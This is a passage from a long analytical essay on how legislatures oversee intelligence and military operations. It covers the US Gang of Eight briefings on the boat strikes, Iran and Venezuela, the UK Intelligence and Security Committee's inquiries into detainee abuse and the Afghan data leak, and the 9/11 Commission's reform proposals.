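A reporter asked Feinstein in 2013 how she could trust the CIA's casualty figures after accusing it of years of lies about interrogation. "I am confident of those figures until I am not confident of them," she replied, in a New York Times article preserved by News Sniffer. She could point to recordings and three years of regular questioning, which gave the committee far more information than it had about the CIA's prisons while they were open. Critics correctly objected that the committee tested the CIA's account almost entirely against material the CIA had chosen. Feinstein admitted a second weakness, telling *The Hill* after the hearing that when members saw something wrong and asked to address it, "you are told no" (quoted by Ross).

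Public reporting has shrunk since 2019, when President Trump revoked the order that required a yearly count including CIA strikes. A 2017 law still requires the Pentagon to report civilian deaths from its own operations, so moving a strike from the military to the CIA removes it from the public figures.

### The boat strikes and the legal opinion

On September 2, 2025, the US military began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it said were carrying drugs. After a strike on November 30, 2026, the total death toll was 249, according to Truthout's *Trump Admin Kills 6 in Boat Strike*, or at least 250, according to Alaska Native News' *6 Killed in Caribbean Boat Bombing*. The administration says the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Many legal experts say that no such conflict exists and that the dead were civilians suspected of a crime.

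These are military strikes, so the CIA reviews do not cover them. The 48-hour rule, read strictly, might not cover them either. It applies to lethal operations against "a specific individual or individuals" and to self-defense, and Representative Sara Jacobs said in October 2025 that Pentagon officials had told lawmakers they did not need to identify the people on board. That month Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the intelligence committees' senior Democrats, complained that they lacked basic facts about the intelligence agencies' part in ten strikes, according to *Vice Chairman Warner, Ranking Member Himes Call for Transparency* (Senator Warner's office, 2025).

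The armed services committees also had trouble getting documents at first. On September 23, Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman in the Senate, and Jack Reed, its senior Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the orders for the strikes. According to Fox News, the Pentagon had not given the committees copies of the orders within 15 days, as the law requires. In October, the senators also asked for the legal reasoning and the list of groups the military considered targets. They published both letters on October 31 because they had received none of the documents, Roll Call (2025) reported.

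The Justice Department's written opinion on the strikes is dated September 5, three days after the first one, according to a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2025). Common Dreams wrote that officials briefed about a dozen Republican senators and no Democrats on October 29, and reportedly showed the Republicans the opinion. Warner said Secretary of State Marco Rubio had personally promised him the opinion. Republican senators Thom Tillis and Lindsey Graham said Democrats should get a briefing too, according to PBS News.

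On November 5 Rubio and Hegseth briefed leaders of both parties together for the first time, as OPB's *Rubio, Hegseth brief lawmakers on boat strikes as frustration grows* (2025) reported. CNN reported that a Justice Department lawyer also discussed the opinion and said it did not cover attacks on Venezuelan soil. Later that month a group of senators asked the administration to publish the opinion, as earlier administrations had done with opinions on strikes in Libya and Syria. It remains secret, and the ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights are suing for its release.

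### The video of the second strike

On November 28, 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that the first boat strike had left two survivors and that a second strike had killed them. It also reported that officials had told lawmakers in two closed briefings that the second strike was meant to sink wreckage that might endanger other ships. Legal experts told PBS News (*What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike*, 2025) that attacking survivors would have been a crime. The laws of war protect shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting.

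Admiral Frank Bradley, who had ordered the second strike, briefed senior members of the national security committees on December 4. They saw the video for the first time, according to *Video shows second strike hit before survivors could flip naro-boat, lawmakers say* (The Washington Post). Bradley argued that the men and the remains of the boat still posed a threat, The Intercept (2025) reported. He had consulted his command's top lawyer before giving the order, according to *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025).

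Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the survivors were trying to right a boat loaded with drugs and that the strike was lawful. Himes agreed that they had been carrying drugs but said they were in no position to continue their mission. In a report copied by Airwars, he called the footage "one of the most troubling things I've seen" in public service. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, accused Hegseth of misleading the public by blaming the "fog of war". Smith said the military had 48 minutes of video of the two men hanging off the boat, according to The Intercept's account, which Occupy SF reposted as *Boat Strike Survivors Clung to Wreckage for Some 45 Minutes* (2025).

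More footage would probably not have settled the argument, because everyone in the room had already seen two men on a wrecked boat. They disagreed about what the men intended and whether cargo could make them a military target. If the country was not at war with the cartels, the first missile was unlawful too, and only the legal opinion could explain why the administration thought otherwise.

The rest of the armed services committees got access to the video on December 17. According to Stars and Stripes (2025), Wicker said the next day that he had seen no evidence of war crimes, and he and his House counterpart, Mike Rogers, declined to pursue the September 2 strike further. Hegseth refused to release the full recording to the public. Democrats could object, but without the majority they could not call hearings or issue subpoenas.

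### What Congress has done since

The defense act that Trump signed that month withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the committees the unedited video and the missing orders. The penalty was modest, and the strikes continued. The Senate rejected a resolution to end them by 51 votes to 48 in October 2025, and the House rejected another by 216 to 210 that December.

In November 2026 Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who had lost his primary, tried to impeach Hegseth. One of his eight articles of impeachment concerned the boat strikes and the killing of the two survivors, according to The Rio Times' *Hegseth Impeachment Cites Trinidad Strike* (2026). Others concerned the war with Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president. The House voted 211 to 204 on November 10 to send the articles to committee, which effectively ended the effort, according to NPR's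 *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth* (2026).

Democrats take over the House in January 2027 and have promised to investigate the Pentagon. In *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, the retired Coast Guard admiral Bert (2026) argues that Congress could end the boat strikes through the annual defense bill. Her most important proposal is to bar any funding for them. House committees will be able to subpoena the legal opinion and the recordings on their own, but a funding ban would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

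## Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

The cases above all come from the United States, where voters elect the president and Congress separately and the two branches have long fought over access to classified information. In Britain, ministers sit in Parliament and keep office only while the House of Commons supports them. A single group of members, the Intelligence and Security Committee, oversees the intelligence agencies for both houses. If the American failures came mainly from rivalry between president and Congress, Britain should have avoided most of them.

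Parliament created the committee in 1994 and strengthened it with the Justice and Security Act 2013. Its nine members come from the Commons and the Lords. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each house then appoints its own members. Ministers cannot serve. The members elect their chair. In 2020 Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, as chair, but the members chose another Conservative, Julian Lewis. The party expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group for several months.

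Before 2013, the head of an agency could refuse to give the committee information. Now only a secretary of state can, according to the notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013*. One ground for refusal is that the material is sensitive and national security requires withholding it.

The committee can examine a particular operation if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over and of significant national interest, if the prime minister asks it to, or if the government volunteers the information. It cannot demand papers in the last case, so it learns about current operations only when the government chooses to tell it. The act has no equivalent of the American rule on reporting covert action in advance.

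The prime minister also controls what the committee publishes. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, it must leave out anything that the prime minister, after consulting it, considers harmful to the agencies' work. The committee says the law sets no deadline for this decision. In October 2019 it sent Johnson a report on Russian interference in British politics. He cleared the report only after the December election, and it came out in July 2020, once there was a new committee to publish it. The committee cannot ask Parliament to overrule the prime minister, whereas the US Senate can, at least in theory, vote to release a secret over the president's objection.

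### The mistreatment of detainees

The committee twice examined whether British agencies had helped the United States and others to abuse prisoners after September 11. In March 2005 it said British personnel had conducted or witnessed just over 2,000 interviews in Afghanistan, Iraq and Guantánamo Bay, and had reported possible breaches of the rules fewer than 15 times. In July 2007 it reported on rendition, the transfer of prisoners between countries outside the normal legal process. It criticized the agencies for being slow to notice what the Americans were doing, but found no evidence that the agencies were complicit in renditions that carried a real risk of torture.

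The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018), which covered 2001 to 2010, gave a very different picture. Human Rights Watch (2018), Forces News and Middle East Eye (*UK involved in torture and rendition of terror suspects, say MPs*) reported many of its figures.

| Cases | What British personnel did |
|---|---|
| 2 | Were party to mistreatment that others carried out |
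| 13 | Saw others mistreat a detainee |
| 25 | Heard from detainees that others had mistreated them |
| 128 | Heard about mistreatment from foreign intelligence services |
| 232 | Supplied questions or intelligence after they knew or suspected mistreatment |
| 198 | Received intelligence from detainees when they knew or should have suspected mistreatment |
| 3 | Paid, or offered to pay, toward a rendition |
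| 28 | Suggested, planned or agreed to a rendition |
| 22 | Supplied intelligence that enabled a rendition |
| 23 | Failed to act to prevent a rendition |

The committee found no evidence that British officers had physically abused anyone themselves, and no "smoking gun" showing a policy of ignoring abuse. But it rejected the agencies' claim that their officers had reported only "isolated incidents", according to the Jersey Evening Post. In 2001 the CIA had briefed the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ (Britain's domestic, foreign and electronic intelligence agencies) in terms that "clearly showed US intent". Dominic Grieve, the committee's chairman, said Britain had tolerated and done things that "we regard as inexcusable", The National reported.

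The conclusions changed mainly because the committee saw more documents. Its early reports had depended on what the agencies chose to show it. Later, judges hearing the case of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the CIA had sent to Morocco, learned that the committee had not received relevant papers. After Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, researchers in Tripoli found letters showing that MI6 had helped deliver two of his opponents to Libya in 2004. The committee's 2007 report had missed both cases. By the time it returned to the subject, it could demand original records, and it read about 40,000 of them.

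The committee could not question the people who had written the documents. Despite its legal right to information, the government refused it access to officers involved in some of the events, according to Scottish Legal News' *Intelligence services’ watchdog finds UK complicity in numerous extraordinary rendition cases*. The committee decided that it could not complete a credible inquiry without them, so it stopped and published what it had. The Senate's study of the CIA's prisons also lacked new interviews, but that committee chose to continue.

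The missing testimony mattered most for the question of what ministers had known. The committee found no documents showing that anyone had told them about the problem before 2005. Jack Straw, foreign secretary until 2006, said he had learned much from the report about agencies he had been in charge of. According to The Independent's *UK tolerated 'inexcusable' treatment of detainees by US after 9/11*, Downing Street had stopped the committee from talking to several key witnesses, and the politicians escaped "relatively unscathed". A prime minister has an obvious interest in such an outcome, even if the politicians belong to another party. Theresa May, prime minister in 2018, said the agencies regretted not recognizing the abuse earlier. Her government decided the following year against a judge-led inquiry.

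### The leak of Afghan applicants' data

In February 2022 an official at the Ministry of Defence sent a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside the government. It seemed to cover about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain because their work with British forces had put them in danger. But it also held hidden data from more than 18,500 applications, according to *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), the campaign group AfghanEvac's summary of a parliamentary inquiry. The ministry discovered the leak only in August 2023, when someone posted part of the data in a Facebook group. Officials feared that the Taliban would use the data to find and kill people.

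Ben Wallace, the defense secretary, wanted a court order to keep the leak out of the news temporarily while the ministry worked out who was in danger. The ministry applied for one on the day he left office. The judge went further and granted a superinjunction, which also forbids disclosing that the order exists. Wallace later told members of Parliament that he would never have sought a superinjunction, according to Bancroft's *Secret gagging order should not have been used*. The order was supposed to last four months, according to Lebanon24's *فشل متوقع.. تحقيق يكشف فضيحة تسريب بيانات 18.5 ألف أفغاني*, which credits the BBC, but it lasted until July 15, 2025. While the order was in force, the government set up the Afghan Response Route, a secret scheme to bring the people at highest risk to Britain.

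In evidence for the Defence Committee's *Afghan Data Breach and Resettlement Schemes* (2026), Wallace's successor, Grant Shapps, explained who in Parliament had known about the leak. The government told the Speakers of both houses and offered a briefing to the leader of the opposition, who at one point did not take it up. For about a month, Shapps resisted his officials' advice to brief John Healey, the opposition's defense spokesman. Healey was briefed on December 12, 2023, and received the court order at the start of the meeting. Shapps said the opposition's foreign affairs spokesman had also accepted a briefing. That is hard to reconcile with Healey's statement to the Commons, published by Westminster Brief, that the other members of the Labour cabinet learned of the leak only after taking office.

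Shapps said that briefing the Commons Speaker brought a degree of parliamentary scrutiny, and perhaps also kept the Speaker from unwittingly allowing a debate. Lincoln Jopp, a Conservative MP, replied that the briefing sounded more like a way to prevent scrutiny.

Shapps chose not to tell the chairs of the Defence Committee and the Intelligence and Security Committee. He told MPs that he did not distrust anyone, but each extra person who knew made a leak slightly more likely, and he was not prepared to raise the risk of deaths by even 1 percent. He also objected to giving top-secret information to MPs outside the Privy Council, whose members swear an oath of secrecy.

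This reasoning is weak for the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members are subject to the Official Secrets Act and routinely read highly classified material. Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi, who chairs the Defence Committee, pointed out that several journalists, activists and Afghans already knew about the leak. Telling one more chairman would have added very little to the danger, though Shapps was right that secrets become harder to keep as more people learn them.

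The superinjunction probably did not compel his decision either. By his own account, the judges wanted more parliamentarians to know as time went on, and the government could have proposed telling the committee's chair. A few political leaders learned the secret, but the cleared committee did not. The arrangement resembled a Gang of Eight briefing without the leaders of the intelligence committees. It was also stricter, because a court order, not just custom, bound the people who knew.

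In May 2024 the High Court ruled that the order should end. Shapps appealed and applied for an indefinite extension, although he told MPs that he had expected to let the order lapse that autumn. He attributed the wording to the lawyers. The Court of Appeal restored the order on June 26, eight days before the general election. The committee had ceased to exist when Parliament dissolved, and Parliament did not appoint a new one until December. Labour won the election, and Healey, who had known the secret in opposition, became defense secretary and kept the order in place for another year.

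Healey asked Paul Rimmer, a former senior civil servant, to reassess the danger. Rimmer concluded in 2025 that appearing in the leaked data was unlikely to "profoundly change" a person's risk, since the Taliban already had plenty of information about its enemies. The High Court then lifted the order. Two days later, the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) demanded the intelligence assessments behind the case. It also asked why government lawyers had told the Court of Appeal that material on the leak could not go to the committee, when the 2013 act does not allow officials to withhold papers because they are classified or sensitive.

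The committee overstated its position slightly, since a minister may refuse some sensitive material on national security grounds. But ministers use that power to refuse requests, and the committee could not request papers about a leak it had never heard of. On July 21 the committee announced an inquiry into the intelligence agencies' part in the affair, and the ministry said it welcomed the inquiry, according to the BBC's *Security committee launches inquiry into Afghan data leak*.

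### What the secrecy cost

The secret scheme that the cabinet approved in December 2023 covered about 200 applicants and their families, roughly 1,600 people in all. By October 2024 it had grown to about 24,000 people. Shapps blamed the judges, saying they had pressed the government to admit more families each time it asked to renew the order. The judges could question ministers about progress, but MPs could not debate how many people Britain should accept or where they would live. Hansard's *Afghanistan Debate* (2025) records a peer saying that Parliament might well have supported the scheme but "we were never asked".

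The ministry estimated the scheme's total cost at about £850 million, of which it had spent about £400 million by July 2025. This estimate excludes legal costs, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. The estimate covers about 7,355 people eligible because of the leak, fewer than a third of the number planned in 2024. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, did not have enough evidence to trust the estimate because the ministry had not recorded the scheme's costs separately. Afghan resettlement as a whole will cost an estimated £5.7 billion by 2033, most of it unrelated to the leak.

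The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons, reported in November 2025 that the Ministry of Defence had not told it or the Intelligence and Security Committee about the Afghan data leak. The Public Accounts Committee's chairman said he was not confident that the ministry could prevent another such leak, according to Arab News' *‘Chaotic’ UK Ministry of Defense criticized over Afghan data leak*.

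In *Afghan allies left in danger by years of delay*, the Defence Committee's July 2026 summary of its findings, MPs accepted that a short period of secrecy might have been justified. They concluded that the injunction had lasted far too long and had displaced scrutiny by Parliament, auditors and the public. In their full report, quoted in EIN's *Defence Committee examines Afghan data breach*, they attributed the costs partly to "policy choices made under the injunction" about the size and pace of the scheme.

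The Defence Committee said a reassessment like Rimmer's should have come much sooner and noted that secrecy had limited whom he could ask. Only one of his sources described a markedly different threat, while the MPs heard from a wider range of people who said the Taliban was still hunting Afghans linked to Britain. The MPs declined to treat his review as conclusive and asked the government to publish rules for any future order of this kind, including when it must notify Parliament.

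### Staff, independence and access to the prime minister

Prime ministers have often had little contact with the Intelligence and Security Committee. In its annual report of December 2023, the committee complained that it had not met a prime minister since December 2014. It has also argued that its staff should leave the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and houses two intelligence bodies the committee oversees. The committee's press officers still had Cabinet Office email addresses in July 2025.

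The most recent dispute concerned Peter Mandelson, whom the government had sacked as ambassador to Washington. In February 2026 the Commons demanded the papers on his appointment. The committee had to decide which passages the government could black out to protect national security or international relations. It does not have that power over its own reports. In May it finished reviewing 337 documents and complained that the government was also removing material on other grounds "far too broadly", as Paul reports in *Redactions to Mandelson files ‘too broad’, says watchdog*. The committee said ministers had no authority to withhold a file on Mandelson's security vetting and should ask Parliament for permission.

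The government maintained that by June 1 it had published everything available except papers the police had asked it to withhold or were still reviewing. On November 5, Little (2026), its senior official at the Cabinet Office, wrote to the committee's chairman, Lord Beamish, that the police had cleared some of the remaining documents. She said her department would consult the committee on any security redactions and expected to finish before Christmas. She thanked the committee for its help but did not address its complaint about the other redactions.

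The government has gone further on secret military spending, which the Public Accounts Committee had long wanted someone in Parliament to examine. In June 2026 it agreed to set up a Commons committee on the nuclear weapons program, which it announced in the Cabinet Office's *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise*. The prime minister would appoint the committee's members. It would operate under Commons rules, with no statute like the 2013 act to guarantee its access to information.

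## Notifying the Gang of Eight of operations in Iran and Venezuela

Grant Shapps argued that briefing the Commons Speaker in private gave Parliament a degree of scrutiny. The Trump administration has made a similar claim about overt military attacks. It has told some or all of the Gang of Eight that an attack was coming and described this as notifying Congress.

The law gives these eight leaders a role only in covert action, where the American role is kept hidden. A bombing raid that the president announces is not covert, so a different law applies, the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed in 1973 over President Nixon's veto. It provides that the president "in every possible instance shall consult with Congress" before sending forces into hostilities, as quoted by Jacobson (2026) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending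 them. Unless Congress approves the operation, he must end it within 60 days, or 90 if he declares an emergency.

Jacobson describes telling the eight leaders in advance as a longstanding practice "supported by federal law". This overstates the legal support, because the War Powers Resolution is seven years older than the Gang of Eight and requires consultation with Congress. Officials follow the practice mostly because it is convenient, since the eight already receive secrets, represent both parties, and can all be called in an evening. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the Obama administration briefed the eight on the events leading up to it, according to Scripps News.

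The group is poorly suited to advising on a war, though. It has no seats for the armed services committees, which oversee the military, and its eight members cannot approve a war on behalf of the other 527 members of Congress. George W. Bush spent months seeking authorization from Congress before invading Iraq (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to Semafor, the last serious bipartisan attempt to authorize force in advance was in 2013, when the Senate considered strikes on Syria.

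The administration handled notice differently in each of three operations.

| | Iran, June 21, 2025 | Venezuela, January 3, 2026 | Iran, February 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Republican leaders heard; one Democrat got a call less than an hour ahead | None of the eight heard | The eight had a briefing four days ahead; seven got a call the night before |
| During or after | The other three Democrats heard | Congressional staff and some leaders heard | The armed services committees heard |
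| Same treatment for both parties | No | Yes beforehand, since nobody heard | Broadly yes |
| Administration's position | The danger was imminent, and it had no duty to call anyone | Leaks would endanger the mission, the timing was uncertain, and it was an arrest | The calls were "congressional notification" |

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

On the evening of June 21, 2025, American forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader John Thune, both Republicans, knew in advance. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also knew, according to *Trump's go-it-alone strategy on Iran risks dividing an already split Congress* (2025), an Associated Press report in Arab News.

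The four Democrats learned much less. An official called Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, at about 6 p.m., a little less than an hour before the strikes began. The official said military action was imminent but did not name the country, according to Ferris and Rimmer's CNN report, *Trump administration briefed top Republicans before Iran strikes, but not some Democrats*. The report originally said Schumer heard only afterward, and they corrected it when the White House objected. Officials tried several times to reach Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, but did not speak to him until after the attack. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, also heard afterward. Himes said he found out from social media.

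White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the calls were a courtesy and the White House "was not obligated to call anyone" because the president had acted within his constitutional powers, according to Axios' *Jeffries fumes at Trump for blindsiding Congress on Iran strikes* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the administration had met the War Powers Resolution's notice requirements by telling members "after the planes were safely out", PolitiFact reported. Trump sent Congress a written report on June 23. Hegseth's argument is reasonable for the report due within 48 hours, but a call after the planes have left cannot meet the separate duty to consult Congress beforehand.

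Johnson defended the decision by saying the danger was too urgent to wait for Congress to act. That might explain why Trump did not ask for a vote, but it does not explain why officials told the Republican leaders and left out Warner and Himes, since two more calls would have taken minutes.

Briefings afterward were also delayed. On June 23 Jeffries complained that he had asked for a Gang of Eight briefing and "it has yet to occur". The administration postponed a classified briefing for all senators from Tuesday to Thursday of that week, according to the Associated Press (2025). The Senate then failed to pass a measure to halt further action.

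### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

In the early hours of January 3, 2026, after months of strikes on boats in the region, American forces bombed targets in Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to face trial in New York. None of the eight leaders received a briefing before the attack began, according to *Republicans largely back Trump on Venezuela action, Democrats decry it as unjustified*, an ABC News report in The Pulse of NH. The Pentagon told congressional staff once the attack was under way. That morning, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Republicans in Congress to build support.

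Trump had indicated weeks earlier that he would not brief lawmakers before any land operation because they might leak. "Congress has a tendency to leak," he told reporters after the raid, according to Michigan Public's *Top Republicans praise Venezuela operation as some lawmakers question legal authority* (2026). Rubio also gave a practical reason, saying the raid depended on conditions that might not be met on a given night, so he could not call people to say "we may do this at some point in the next 15 days" (Newsday quotes him more fully).

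Senator Chris Coons later pressed Rubio on this at a hearing, pointing out that the military had rehearsed the raid for months. Rubio replied that the raid had not been a realistic option until late December, when negotiations with Maduro failed. He also said that the plan had leaked through a Pentagon contractor, and that publication would have put lives at risk or forced the military to cancel, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio says Maduro capture was ‘trigger-based operation’*.

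Rubio was right that a leak could have killed people, but the leak he described came from the executive branch's side, and he did not claim that any of the eight had caused one. His point about timing is weaker, because an official can tell eight people that an operation is possible without giving them a date. Rubio did this before the attack on Iran, eight weeks after the Maduro raid. The Maduro raid, however, put soldiers on the ground in a hostile capital, where a leak would have done more harm.

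The administration defended the raid as an arrest. Cotton told Fox News that Congress did not need notice every time the executive branch arrested someone. The Justice Department argued in a memo that the raid did not amount to war and that the president has inherent power to authorize law enforcement, according to a House Republican Policy Committee summary. Just Security's *Congress, the President, and the Use of Military Force in Venezuela* argued that the raid needed authorization even by the department's own standards, partly because it aimed to remove a sitting head of state. Trump weakened the arrest argument by announcing that the United States would "run" Venezuela until a transition.

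The administration also could not rely on the looser rules for covert action, which let a president give notice late if he explains why. Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University, told Jacobson that the raid "simply cannot fit" the legal definition of covert action. The military had planned the raid in secret, but the government never meant to hide who had done it.

Himes said Rubio had "repeatedly denied to Congress" that the administration intended to force regime change. Rubio's account of a late decision may explain those denials, but it also means members were relying on an outdated answer when the raid began. Susan Collins, a Republican senator, said Congress should have heard earlier, according to The Daily Signal. On January 5, two days after the raid, the administration briefed the Gang of Eight, and it also invited leaders of the armed services and foreign affairs committees.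 A Senate resolution against further intervention won enough Republican votes to advance, but it failed after Trump persuaded two of those senators to change their minds.

### The strikes on Iran in February 2026

The administration gave much more notice before it attacked Iran again. On Tuesday, February 24, a few hours before Trump's State of the Union address, Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight for an hour on possible military action. On Friday night he called all eight members to tell them the attack was coming, and he reached seven. The United States and Israel began their strikes early on Saturday, February 28. Officials informed the armed services committees only after the strikes began, according to *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026), an NPR report published by KIOS.

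The *Washington Post* reported that Himes was the member who missed the call, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026), but people familiar with the calls told Semafor that both Himes and Warner had advance warning. Under either account, leaders of both parties knew about the attack in advance this time.

Mediaite's *WH Says ‘Gang of Eight’ Was Notified Ahead of US-Israeli Strikes* quotes Leavitt as saying that Rubio had called the eight "to provide congressional notification". The Tuesday briefing came closer to consultation than anything in the other two operations, because the leaders had four days to object. Schumer said after the briefing that the administration should "make its case" to the country, but he could not describe what he had heard, and the administration did not ask Congress for a vote. Himes, whose opinion had no formal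 weight before the attack, said afterward that everything he had heard, before and after the strikes, confirmed that this was "a war of choice with no strategic endgame".

The eight met officials again on Monday, March 2. Trump had justified the war as a response to imminent threats. Jeffries said that after two briefings he had seen "zero evidence" of an imminent attack on the United States, and Warner also said there had been no such threat. Schumer said he "can't talk about a classified briefing" and would say only that he left with more questions than he had going in, according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Who Have Been Briefed On Iran* (2026). The leaders could contradict the president in general terms but could not show the public what the evidence was or why they found it weak.

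Rubio gave reporters a different explanation. He said the administration had expected Israel to strike and Iran to retaliate against American forces, so it attacked first. He later tried to retract this.

The 60-day limit did not lead to a vote either. On May 1 Trump wrote to Congress that the deadline did not apply because hostilities had "terminated", though he also made clear that the war might be far from over (PBS News, *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply*, 2026). On June 3 a handful of House Republicans joined the Democrats to pass a resolution to halt the military action (Mascaro, *Republicans defy Trump in shock move, passing resolution in Congress*, 2026), but it did not end the conflict. In November the administration was considering resuming strikes, and some Democrats were still looking for a way to stop the war.

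### Suspended reports and a delayed complaint

Members of Congress need a regular supply of intelligence to check what officials tell them in briefings. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026), which Reuters published on November 3, 2026, reported that lawmakers and their staff briefly received no intelligence reports from the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, in the days after the June 2025 strikes on Iran and again after the capture of Maduro. Gabbard's team had accused lawmakers of leaking to the press, according to the full report, which NDTV carried.

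The evidence for these two interruptions comes from two unnamed people, and Reuters did not say how many days they lasted. Even if they were short, they mattered because the office cut off written intelligence when members had most use for it, as they tried to judge an attack that most of them had not known about. The law allows some withholding to protect sensitive sources, but a general suspicion of leaks is a poor reason to stop a whole series of reports.

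NDTV's version also reports that Gabbard's office stopped briefing Congress on threats to elections in 2025, and that the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, a group in her office that combines the views of the 18 intelligence agencies. None of the council's assessments since then had focused on the Iran war, according to five current and former officials.

The agencies disputed part of this. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in providing assessments through the council and the president's daily briefing. An official in the director's office said the number of assessments remained close to "historic trendlines". The office also said Jay Clayton, the current director, was committed to keeping decision-makers informed. Officials confirmed that he had resumed the election briefings. None of the published replies addressed the two interruptions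 in reports to Congress.

Gabbard's office was also slow to pass on the whistleblower complaint about her. The complaint took more than eight months to reach the Gang of Eight, arriving about a month after the Maduro raid. According to Warner and Himes, her office cited executive privilege and gave the eight leaders only a redacted copy of the underlying intelligence report.

Executive privilege is a claim that the president may keep some communications from Congress altogether. It differs from a claim of secrecy, since all eight leaders may receive the government's most sensitive findings. Gabbard's own office held the missing passages, and without them the leaders could not properly judge whether the employee was right about her.

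### What a new majority can change

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026), nearly three in four voters told pollsters that the Iran war was a major factor in their vote. The new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027.

Each party always holds four seats in the Gang of Eight, so the result does not give Democrats more. Jeffries will probably become Speaker, and Himes will chair the House intelligence committee, but both already had the right to be told about covert actions disclosed only to the eight. The president will still decide whether to limit a finding to the eight and whether to call them before an open attack.

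The new majority will control committee agendas, hearings and most subpoenas. Himes plans to investigate the firing of intelligence analysts, the breakdown in intelligence sharing and American covert efforts overseas, according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies*. As the senior minority member he could ask for documents, but as chairman he will be much better placed to compel an answer. Even so, a chair can demand documents but "cannot force the administration to comply", according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026).

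Democrats will also be able to pass resolutions and spending limits that Republican leaders opposed. They will have at least 250 seats in the House and 54 in the Senate, according to the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). Overriding a veto takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes when all seats are filled and everyone votes, so they would need dozens of Republicans to force Trump to end a war. They could more easily refuse to pass new money for it, because that would leave him no bill to veto.

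The election makes it harder for the White House to defend telling mainly Republicans before an attack, as it did in June 2025, because doing so again would leave out the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader.

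## The 9/11 Commission's verdict and the reforms Congress did not adopt

The best-known attempt to give the congressional intelligence committees new powers followed the September 11 attacks. Congress created the independent, bipartisan 9/11 Commission in November 2002 to investigate the attacks, and the commission published its final report on July 22, 2004. The commission recommended reorganizing the intelligence agencies under a single national director. It also called congressional oversight of intelligence and counterterrorism "dysfunctional" and warned that the rest of its plan would not work unless Congress changed too.

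The commissioners interviewed many members of Congress and their staff and found widespread dissatisfaction in both parties. They concluded that the intelligence committees lacked "the power, influence, and sustained capability" needed for oversight. They expected resistance to change because members value their committee assignments almost as much as the maps of their districts.

### Who controls the money

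Congress handles most spending on government agencies in two steps. The intelligence committees take part only in the first, in which an authorizing committee writes the bill that sets up or continues a program and recommends how much to spend on it. The appropriations committee then provides the money, and it can provide more or less than recommended.

In 2004 each appropriations committee divided the money for 15 intelligence agencies and offices among five subcommittees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consolidating Intelligence Appropriation and Authorization in a Single Committee*. The defense subcommittees controlled most of it, because about 80 percent of intelligence spending went to agencies inside the Defense Department. An agency that failed to persuade an intelligence committee could therefore try again with the appropriators. They kept funding the stealth satellite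 after the Senate Intelligence Committee had voted to cancel it.

The Commission's vice chairman was Lee Hamilton, who had accepted Robert McFarlane's false denials in 1985. He told the House committee that "unless you can control the money, you're not going to get effective oversight". He also argued that only Congress could oversee intelligence independently, because reporters and interest groups did not have the information. He underrated the reporters, who by the end of 2005 had revealed the CIA's secret prisons and the NSA's warrantless surveillance. The committees had not stopped either program.

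The commissioners also objected to the Senate committee's eight-year term limit, because they wanted members to stay long enough to build up expertise.

### The two options

The 9/11 Commission proposed that Congress either create a joint intelligence committee, modeled on the former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, or give a single committee in each house power over both authorization and appropriations. Under either option the committee would be small, with perhaps seven or nine members from each house, so that each member would feel responsible for its work. At the time, the Senate intelligence committee had 17 members and the House intelligence committee had 20.

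The majority party would have at most one more seat on the committee than the minority. Four members would also serve on other panels, one each from armed services, judiciary, foreign affairs and the defense appropriations subcommittee. Members would have no term limits, and a nonpartisan staff would work for the whole committee. The committee would have subpoena power and a subcommittee that handled only oversight, not the yearly budget. The committee would also report problems to all members of both houses.

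The Commission's two options were a joint committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and a single committee in each house that could both authorize and appropriate. They differed more than its report suggested. Hamilton's argument about money supports the second option, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy never had the power to appropriate.

Neither option addressed how much the president must tell the overseers. In July 2004 most members of the two intelligence committees had never heard of the NSA program or the CIA's interrogation techniques. A nine-member committee would have known just as little if the administration had briefed only its leaders. Control of funding might have helped indirectly, as it did in 1983, when the Senate committee withheld approval of money for the contras until Reagan rewrote his finding.

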